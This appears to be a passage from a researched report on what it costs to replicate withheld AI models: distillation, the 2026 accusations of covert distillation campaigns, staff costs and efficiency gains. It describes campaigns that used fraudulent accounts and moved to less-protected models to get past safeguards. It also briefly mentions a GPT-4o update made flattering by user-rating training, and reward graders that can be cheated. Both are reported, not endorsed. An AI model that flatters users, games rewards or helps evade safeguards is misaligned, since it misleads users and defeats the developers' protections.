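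The evidence against this is that the best closed models have not drawn further ahead of open ones overall, which Interconnects calls surprising given how much more compute their developers have. This is also evidence against a large advantage from usage data, since those developers have had far more users too. User approval can also be a poor reward signal. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

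Open-weight developers are gaining users as well. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. But when another company hosts the weights, that company receives the usage records, and the developer may see none of them. Developers who publish their weights therefore lose some of the data that would help train their next model.

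Usage data is probably an important advantage for products that people work with all day, and a minor one for skills that a program can grade. WildChat is a small public substitute, a set of a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to a chatbot. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how people use today's agents.

### Scarcity by nature, by law and by price

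Usage data is scarce because collecting it takes time and a product that people want to use. People who can judge frontier work are also scarce, and higher pay moves them from one project to another but doesn't quickly create more of them. Neither shortage matters much to an actor seeking a capability that is already two years old, because by then more people, and often cheap models, can judge the answers.

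Copyright restricts the use of books and news archives and the republication of a corpus, which constrains companies that have assets to lose. A criminal gang can download the same pirate libraries that Anthropic used for free, and a state can ignore foreign copyright at home. Copyright is therefore a barrier mostly for universities, start-ups and others who obey it, and does almost nothing to stop the actors people worry about most.

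Ordinary preference data, example answers and most environments are scarce only because they are expensive. A gang with $2 million could buy 1,000 to 10,000 tasks if it spent all its money on them and found a supplier willing to deal with it. That is far too few to match a laboratory that buys hundreds of thousands, but it may be enough to train one narrow skill. Tasks also become free whenever someone publishes an equivalent set. Nvidia doubled its stock of free tasks from 1 million to 2 million when it launched Nemotron 3 Ultra.

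## Training on another model's outputs

A developer who can't afford thousands of expert answers can instead train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the student. The teacher's weights can stay private because the student trains only on text, which the teacher's owner sells.

### From prompts to a trained student

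The developer first gathers prompts for the skills it wants, such as mathematics problems or bug reports. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher outputs. It then drops duplicates, wrong answers and problems the student can already solve. Finally, it trains the student to predict the teacher's text, one token at a time.

Filtering can make the training data better than the teacher's average output. If a teacher solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, eight attempts have a 98% chance of including at least one correct solution, which a program that checks answers can pick out.

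The version of the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015 uses more than text. A model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, and a developer who has the teacher's probability for each of them at every position can train the student to minimise

loss = −Σ p(x) × log q(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token x, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With text alone, the developer sees only the token the teacher happened to choose, and the loss is −log q for that token. Averaged over enough samples, the two losses are equal. But a continuation to which the teacher gives a 1% chance appears only about once in a hundred samples, so the student learns more slowly from text.

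In 2024, Google measured the benefit of training on full probabilities for its Gemma 2 models. A student model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, averaged 67.7% on three tests when it learned from a larger model's probabilities and 60.3% when it learned from the text alone.

Paid interfaces usually return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, so full probabilities are mostly available to developers who distil their own models or open-weight ones. Many paid interfaces also show a summary instead of the raw reasoning.

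### What distillation saves

The largest saving is on annotation. At $25 per million output tokens, roughly what Anthropic has charged for its Opus models, a 4,000-token answer costs 10 cents, compared with $255 for the expert answer priced earlier. A million answers from the teacher model would cost about $100,000, though long inputs, which are common in agentic work, could multiply that. Training a student model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on those 4 billion tokens would take about 730 GPU-hours and cost less than $1,500.

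Distillation also replaces some of the trial and error in reinforcement learning. In the example based on Xiaomi's run, one useful success might cost $3,500 when the model rarely succeeds. A teacher model that succeeds half the time can supply a worked solution for a few dollars at most.

A developer training on another model's outputs still needs a capable base model. Gudibande and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the resulting models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the raters were mostly responding to ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which is easy to copy. On tasks that the training examples barely covered, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding examples.

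### The small reasoning models of early 2025

Three projects in January 2025 made distilled reasoning look very cheap. Each started from a version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The table gives scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

| Student | Examples | Training time on H100s | Score before | Score after | Teacher's score |
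|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 (Berkeley) | 17,000 | 152 hours | 16.7% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| s1 (Stanford and others) | 1,000 | 7 hours | 26.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | not published | not reported | 72.6% | 79.8% |

The Sky-T1 team put its training cost at less than $450, and seven H100-hours cost $14 at $2 an hour. These sums exclude failed experiments, staff and Alibaba's spending on Qwen. The scores are also noisy, since the two teams' results for the same starting model differed by three problems.

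The s1 team chose its 1,000 problems from about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. A model trained on all 59,000 took 394 hours to train and solved only one more problem than the model trained on the chosen 1,000. A model trained on 1,000 problems picked at random scored 36.7%. Qwen had probably learned most of the mathematics in pretraining, so a few good demonstrations were enough to teach it to reason at length before answering.

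DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning gave a score of 47%, compared with 72.6% from distillation. A model of this size may not need a teacher to reach 72.6%, though distillation was cheaper. In March 2025 Alibaba reported 79.5% for QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that it had trained with reinforcement learning.

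### Measurements from 2026

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much a small student model gains from the reasoning of current commercial models. Its student was Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters.

| Training data | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
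| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The jump on the easier test is less impressive than it looks. A base model that scores below 1% may not be presenting its answers in the expected form, and Meta reports about 78% on GSM8K for its own post-trained version of the same model. On the harder test, adding reasoning to the training data raised scores by one to five points over training on answers alone. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text, so hiding the raw reasoning weakens distillation but doesn't prevent it.

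A developer may also be able to reconstruct the missing reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a model to write reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. With the questions and answers held fixed, students trained on this text scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher in two comparisons than students trained on the teacher's own reasoning. The model that wrote the reasoning had learned only from Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms permit such use. If the result holds more widely, a closed model's answers may be nearly as useful to a follower as its hidden reasoning.

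For a narrow task, the developer may not need to train the student at all. In *D-Skill* (2026), a program compared the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with that of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna and wrote the lessons into a document for Luna to read. This cost $3.28 for 99 spreadsheet tasks. With the document, Luna closed 83% of its gap with Terra on the spreadsheet test and 95% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Both models are closed, and the lessons apply only to the kind of task they came from, so this falls far short of replicating Terra.

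### Where students fall short

Long agentic work is harder to distil than short answers. A student that imitates the teacher's steps will sometimes make a mistake the teacher never made, and the training data contains no example of how to recover from it. If the student has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step, it has a 37% chance of staying on the path for 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of staying on it for 500. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because real agents can recover from many errors. One remedy is to let the student attempt the task and have the teacher correct it, but this requires access to the teacher throughout training.

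The teacher's ability also limits what distillation alone can achieve. Filtering can select the teacher's best attempts, but it can't supply a correct example for a problem the teacher never solves. To go further, a student needs other training, such as the reinforcement learning that the DeepScaleR team added to a model distilled from R1. A developer who wants to surpass the teacher therefore has to pay for tasks, graders and computing, much as the teacher's developer did.

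Skills outside the training examples may transfer better now than they did in 2023. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its own research found distillation can help a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the examples contain little about those subjects. It also says the teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student. Anthropic gives no scores or student sizes, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effect.

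### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025, after R1's release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the accusation on 12 February 2026 in a letter to a US House committee. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter as describing "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. Google made similar claims that month, according to Lawfare.

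Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures on 23 February. It said that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Coding and the use of software tools were among the main targets. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

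The volumes in Anthropic's September report were much larger:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

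All these figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips for China.

Even if the counts are accurate, they overstate the amount of training text. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that it saw Moonshot save at least some of the resulting exchanges for training. In other requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Z.ai had it write tasks and clean training data, as they might have had a paid expert do. At 10 cents per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $15 million at list price, a small sum for a company of its size.

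Anthropic says Xiaomi used Claude's answers to prepare data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The $2.62 million Xiaomi reported for MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning, cited earlier, may therefore leave out help from a much more expensive model, although Anthropic does not link those answers to that run.

### Replies and official action

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek had answered OpenAI's earlier charge in the review documents published with its *Nature* paper on R1, saying that R1 had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models but that the web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-generated text. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot told Chinese media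 Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's design rather than distillation.

The US government took up the accusations in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, blamed mostly China-based actors in a memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies claimed that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

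China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). For example, Nvidia used a Qwen model to write training questions for Nemotron, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Qwen and Kimi are open-weight models, whereas the American complaint is about covert use of closed models against their owners' terms.

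Distillation is not illegal in itself. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that in July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions where covert distillation campaigns amount to theft of intellectual property. By mid-October the US government had not put any company on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, but does not restrict their access to models.

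### How much of the followers' progress it explains

No sound estimate exists of how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. According to The Straits Times, a US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI industry. Measuring its effect properly would require training the same base model twice, with and without the teacher's data, and no accused developer has published such a comparison.

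Judging by the available numbers, distillation matters much more for post-training than for pretraining. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 4,000 tokens each, they would contain about 0.6 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. But the R1 distillations used only 800,000 examples, so 151 million exchanges is an enormous amount of post-training data. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, likewise expects measures against distillation to delay intermediate releases, and limits on computing power to delay the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

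Better defences against distillation offer a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on it. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. A month later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing one anonymous source, that Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5 was late, partly because of such safeguards. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of Z.ai's current model, so it could have been late anyway, and Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that week. Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time and money on coding and agentic skills, but the claim that it is the main reason they have kept up remains unproven.

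### A barrier with a paid entrance

Withholding weights therefore doesn't keep T(t) at the cost of independent replication. Suppose a final run costs $500 million, half of it for post-training, and distillation could cut the post-training cost by 90%, though nobody has measured the real saving at the frontier. A developer who also has to pay for pretraining would spend $275 million instead of $500 million, but one who already has an equally good base model would spend $25 million instead of $250 million. If costs halve every year, the gang with $2 million could afford to post-train such a base model in 3.6 years instead of 7.

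A developer can reduce this leakage by restricting the interface too. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. It also says Z.ai gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable because of the model's safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which Z.ai's staff considered less well protected. One company's defences therefore help little while a comparable teacher is easier to reach, and they can't recover answers a follower has already saved. If that follower publishes its student's weights, even actors who could never have run such a campaign can benefit by downloading them.

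## Skilled staff and unwritten know-how

Training a model requires skilled staff, even if the model only learns from another model's answers. An actor may be unable to pay them, or may hire good engineers and still lack knowledge that other developers gained from their own training runs and never published. Company accounts give a fair idea of the pay, but the evidence on unpublished knowledge comes mostly from case histories.

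### What AI companies spend on people

Epoch AI divided the spending of three companies by type, using press reports for Anthropic and listing documents for the two Chinese developers:

| | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | January to September 2025 | January to June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
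| Staff | at most $2.9 billion | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other | included under staff | $86 million | $48 million |
| Compute as a share of the total | 70% | 57% | 62% |

At all three companies, computing cost more than everything else combined. The staff figures cover the whole payroll, including people who sell the products, yet they equal only 34% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 39% at Z.ai. The Anthropic column is the least certain because it rests on a projection made near the end of the year. Anthropic's prospectus later put its 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion instead of $6.8 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

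Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, about a quarter of what it spent on compute, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That figure leaves out the large cost of restricted stock units, which many employees hold and which turn into shares after a period of work. Because these awards also depend on the stock market listing, Anthropic had recorded no expense for them by the end of June. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* puts the remaining expense at $23.7 billion, over 2.1 years on average. Spread evenly, that is about $11 billion a year, more than Anthropic's recorded personnel costs at their current annual rate. This accounting charge takes no cash from Anthropic, but a newcomer whose shares are worth little would have to offer cash instead.

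### The price of one employee

Anthropic's personnel costs in the third quarter were about $322,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 employees, or $1.3 million a year. Stock made up nearly two thirds of that. Listing documents for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which reported about 385 and 880 employees, imply personnel costs of about $165,000 per person a year at both. A Chinese developer can therefore employ about eight people for the recorded cost of one at Anthropic.

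The best-documented pay figures come from applications for American work visas, which list salaries but not stock. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* gives 2025 salaries of $200,000 to $530,000 for 29 technical employees at OpenAI and $300,000 to $690,000 for 14 at Anthropic. A few offers that year were far higher. The New York Times reported that Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but he had reason to make a competitor's offers sound excessive.

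By 2026, a company hiring from a leading developer also had to replace the stock a person would give up by leaving. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June, and that holders could not yet exercise $48.1 billion of them. That averages about $9 million per current employee, although early employees probably hold most of it.

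### How small a team can be

An actor doesn't need 5,300 people to train a model. Anthropic had already built frontier models by the end of 2024, when it had only about 940 employees, and most of its staff joined later. DeepSeek's V3 report names about 200 contributors, including data annotators and business staff, compared with 941 for Gemini.

A small group can be enough because the same training code can control 2,000 chips or 20,000, although the larger cluster brings new problems. DeepSeek also concentrated on text models and had few products to support. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he hires mostly recent graduates, but they joined an organisation with unusual experience. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had been running a cluster of about 10,000 A100s since 2021.

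If DeepSeek's 200 contributors cost as much as MiniMax's employees, their pay came to $33 million a year, about six times the cost of V3's final run. They also worked on other models, so this is not the staff cost of V3, but it shows that the balance between spending on people and on computing depends on the size of the run. Pay also doesn't fall as chips and training methods improve. Twelve engineers at $165,000 each would use up the hypothetical gang's $2 million in a year, leaving almost nothing to rent chips. The earlier estimates of how long the gang must wait assumed that the whole cost halves every year, so they are too short if pay is a large part of that cost.

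### What the OPT-175B logbook records

Meta trained OPT-175B in the winter of 2021–22 to match GPT-3, and published a 114-page logbook by the engineers who kept the run going. The run used 992 A100 GPUs, or 124 servers if each held the usual eight. According to *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), hardware failures over two months forced at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team took more than 100 servers out of service.

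In ordinary training one faulty chip stops all the others, because each step needs results from every chip. The software therefore saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, and restarts from the latest one. A standard approximation for the best interval is

√(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

During OPT-175B's training, hardware failed about every 14 hours. If saving a checkpoint took half a minute, the best interval between saves was about 29 minutes, and saving and repeated work would have wasted only about 3% of the time. But Lockwood estimates that the run was productive for only 52–59% of the 56 to 63 days it took. At the logged hourly price, the cluster would cost $3.4 million to $3.8 million for the whole run, compared with $1.98 million for the productive hours alone. Most of the difference came from work that the 3% estimate leaves out,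 such as finding the faulty machine and dealing with unstable training.

Instability shows up in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss should fall during training, but in this run it sometimes shot up and stayed up. Zhang and colleagues found that they could usually recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Choosing the checkpoint was the hard part. They learned to watch two signals: a multiplier that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero, and the size of the values in the model's last layer. Restarts worked better from a checkpoint where the multiplier was still at least 1 and the values were about to shrink. The team also tried a simpler method of updating the weights, but progress soon stopped and they switched back.

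Choosing the data mixture, or how much of the training text should be code, web pages, books and so on, takes practice too. Meta's team dropped parts of one public collection because training on them made a model with 1.3 billion parameters unstable. Results from small models don't always hold for a large run, and a talk on OPT-175B at the engineering conference @Scale discussed this problem. Designing rewards for reinforcement learning calls for similar judgement, since a developer often has to read what the model did to discover that a grader can be cheated.

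Larger clusters make these skills more valuable. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, or about one every three hours. It still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time. At the same failure rate per chip, the 162,000 H100s needed to repeat Grok 4's run in 90 days would have a failure every 19 minutes. If each save took half a minute, the simple method would waste 23% of the time. Experienced teams avoid much of this waste by saving in the background and keeping spare machines ready.

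Much of this knowledge can now be learned from courses and papers instead of from experience. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes, uses the logbook as its main example. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) taught a session for people who knew supercomputers but might be new to language models, covering checkpoints, automatic restarts and other lessons from real runs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) lists frequent hardware failures among the main difficulties and proposes a way to schedule tests so that developers see results sooner. DeepSeek reported that instability never forced it to return to an earlier checkpoint while training V3. An actor repeating a run from two years ago can learn from other people's mistakes, but one building the largest cluster yet will meet some problems that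 no one has met before.

### How GPT-3-like models spread

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities ranked expertise second to compute among the obstacles to replication. It followed nine models, including GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months but didn't publish it until December 2021. OPT-175B, which came 23 months after GPT-3, was the first explicit replication attempt that Cottier counted as a success. He was 85% confident that only companies that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million, sometimes with academic or state partners, had publicly built such models.

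The study estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a difference due mostly to Meta's better chips. GPT-3 had a core team of 25 people, while OPT-175B had 11. For a typical project of this kind, Cottier estimated that salaries cost $1.7 million and total compute cost 16 times as much, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81 times. The salary estimate understates the cost of expertise because it omits benefits and the cost of finding the right people.

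He found that skill and money can partly replace each other. He judged that only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute. With about $10 million, he thought a team of four with two years' combined experience of training large models could do it, because it could pay for more failed attempts. If an expert team gets 50% utilisation and spends half its compute budget on the final run, a quarter of the computing it pays for, measured at peak speed, goes into the finished model. A newer team that gets 30% utilisation and spends a fifth of its budget on the final run puts only 6% into the finished model, so it needs about four times as much money. T(t), the cost of training an equal model, therefore varies between actors.

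These are rough judgements from a few cases, one of which is doubtful. Cottier later wrote that he would probably no longer call OPT-175B a successful replication. In Meta's own tests, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. Meta may have fallen slightly short even though it had a published description of GPT-3, similar compute and experienced staff. Differences in training data could explain any shortfall just as well as missing know-how.

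### Lessons from the atomic bomb

Sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers, who described relying on judgement because their computer programs only approximated an explosion. New designers spent years learning from older ones when to trust the programs' results.

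MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared nuclear weapons programmes. The Soviet Union and Britain took longer than the United States to build their first bombs, although they should have been faster if documents were enough. The Los Alamos laboratory tested a bomb in July 1945, 27 months after it opened. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of that bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs by 1945, but did not test a copy until August 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons, the skill could fade so far that a country would have to reinvent much of it.

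The comparison doesn't isolate know-how, because the later programmes also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium. In an American experiment in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience designed a bomb from public information in about three years, and experts judged that it would probably have worked. This is some evidence against the importance of unwritten know-how, although the physicists never had to build the bomb.

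The argument applies only partly to language models. Published training code records many decisions that an engineer would otherwise have to explain, and anyone can run it. Such code helped two students with no experience in the field replicate GPT-2, although Leahy had earlier got poor results with plenty of hardware. Software mistakes also often show up within hours, whereas a bomb designer might wait months for a test.

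People also carry knowledge between AI developers much more freely than they did between nuclear states. Several of GPT-3's authors left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. This helps companies that can hire openly much more than it helps a gang, which can download the code but can't easily recruit someone from Anthropic.

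Closed developers now publish little about how they train their best models, and even detailed papers usually leave out most of the failed attempts. Few people have managed a training run on 100,000 chips. Unwritten know-how is therefore probably a serious barrier at the frontier, but a modest one for capabilities that open-weight developers have already reached and described.

### Well-funded developers that fell short

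Meta's experience best supports the view that money isn't enough. It had plenty of chips and had already trained successful models, but Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025, and Meta postponed the largest version. Business Insider found that only three of the first Llama paper's 14 authors still worked at the company. Meta then spent heavily on people. PYMNTS reports that it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's head, Alexandr Wang.

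The departures may have hurt Llama 4, but so may poor data, a bad design choice or pressure to release on time. Meta's hiring shows that its managers thought talent was the problem, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of what different teams did with the same resources. Apple's case is even less clear. It delayed an improved version of Siri in 2025 and agreed in January 2026 to base its models on Google's Gemini. Apple had plenty of money but had bought far fewer AI chips than its rivals, so a lack of compute could explain much of the delay.

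By contrast, xAI released Grok 3, a model close to the best of its time, 19 months after Musk announced the company in July 2023. Its founding team had 12 members, many of them from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. This suggests that a rich newcomer can acquire the necessary know-how by hiring a few people who already have it, but not that the same money would have worked without them.

### Whether AI systems can supply the expertise

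AI agents already do much of the technical work at the leading developers. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing Anthropic's filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. At the prices customers pay, Anthropic's own use of Claude has cost more than its staff, excluding stock compensation, every month since April. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

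More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. A simple formula helps to explain how both can be true. If agents make a share c of the work s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by a factor of

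1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ s).

If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes 45 times faster, the whole project goes slightly less than twice as fast. The remaining half includes waiting for experiments to finish and deciding which ones to run.

Outside tests point to the same limit. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit the results of PostTrainBench, where agents did much worse at post-training than the models' developers.

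AI agents probably lower the barrier most for an actor who lacks ordinary engineers. They can set up published training code, find errors in it and explain the OPT-175B logbook's entries on an unstable run, but they can't look up anything closed developers haven't published. An inexperienced team would also have trouble noticing an agent's mistakes, and discovering them by trial and error on a large run would cost millions of dollars. Anthropic has the best access to Claude and a strong incentive to replace expensive staff with it, yet its workforce has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024.

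## How efficiency gains lower the price of a fixed capability

As training methods improve, reaching a given capability takes less computing, although staff pay doesn't fall. The cost of training a model equal to a withheld one, T(t), therefore falls every year, even if the developer never publishes anything.

### The formula and its parts

If the cost falls by the same factor g every year, then

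T(t) = T(0) ÷ g^t,

and an actor with budget B can afford the training after

ln(T(0) ÷ B) ÷ ln g

years. The earlier examples, in which costs halved every year, assumed g = 2.

The price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year because chips do more computing per dollar, algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, and models learn more per token from better data. These gains multiply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 1.4 times a year. If better algorithms and data together also cut the required compute to a third each year, g is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2.

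The effects of algorithms and data are hard to separate because developers usually improve both from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data accounts for most of the efficiency gain. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs don't differ nearly that much. Distillation shows how much data can matter. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

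That 3% leaves out the compute used for the teacher model. Better data can also be expensive, as the prices of training environments show. The total cost of a capability therefore probably falls more slowly than its training compute.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model to the systems' size, training data, date and skill at predicting text. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), they found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year, which most authors round to three. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to gains of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives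 a similar range of two to six.

The study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the statistics can't properly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Epoch AI reports an argument that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Ho and four co-authors took a different approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models that took different tests on a common scale of capability. It models capability as

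C = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The central estimates are k = 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year among the most capable models. One year of better methods is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

The exponent makes this result very sensitive to k. If k were a fifth smaller and b rose at the same rate, the result would be a factor of nine per year. The estimate of k came from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families, and using other families gives results from 2 to 50.

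The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For each level on the index, it picks out every model that reached the level with less training compute than any before it, then fits a line through those models. The median gain across levels is 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each line is about 60. Gains at individual levels range from 2 to 30,000 times a year, so neither summary is precise. The author's estimate is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

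Tadepalli's October 2026 paper pools four earlier estimates, including Ho's from 2024, into a more cautious estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight goes to an estimate of how fast the computing needed to run models has fallen, because the paper is about how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. Its figure is therefore only indirect evidence about training costs.

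| Estimate | What falls | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Training compute | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, models with the best methods | Training compute | 9 | 3 to 40 |
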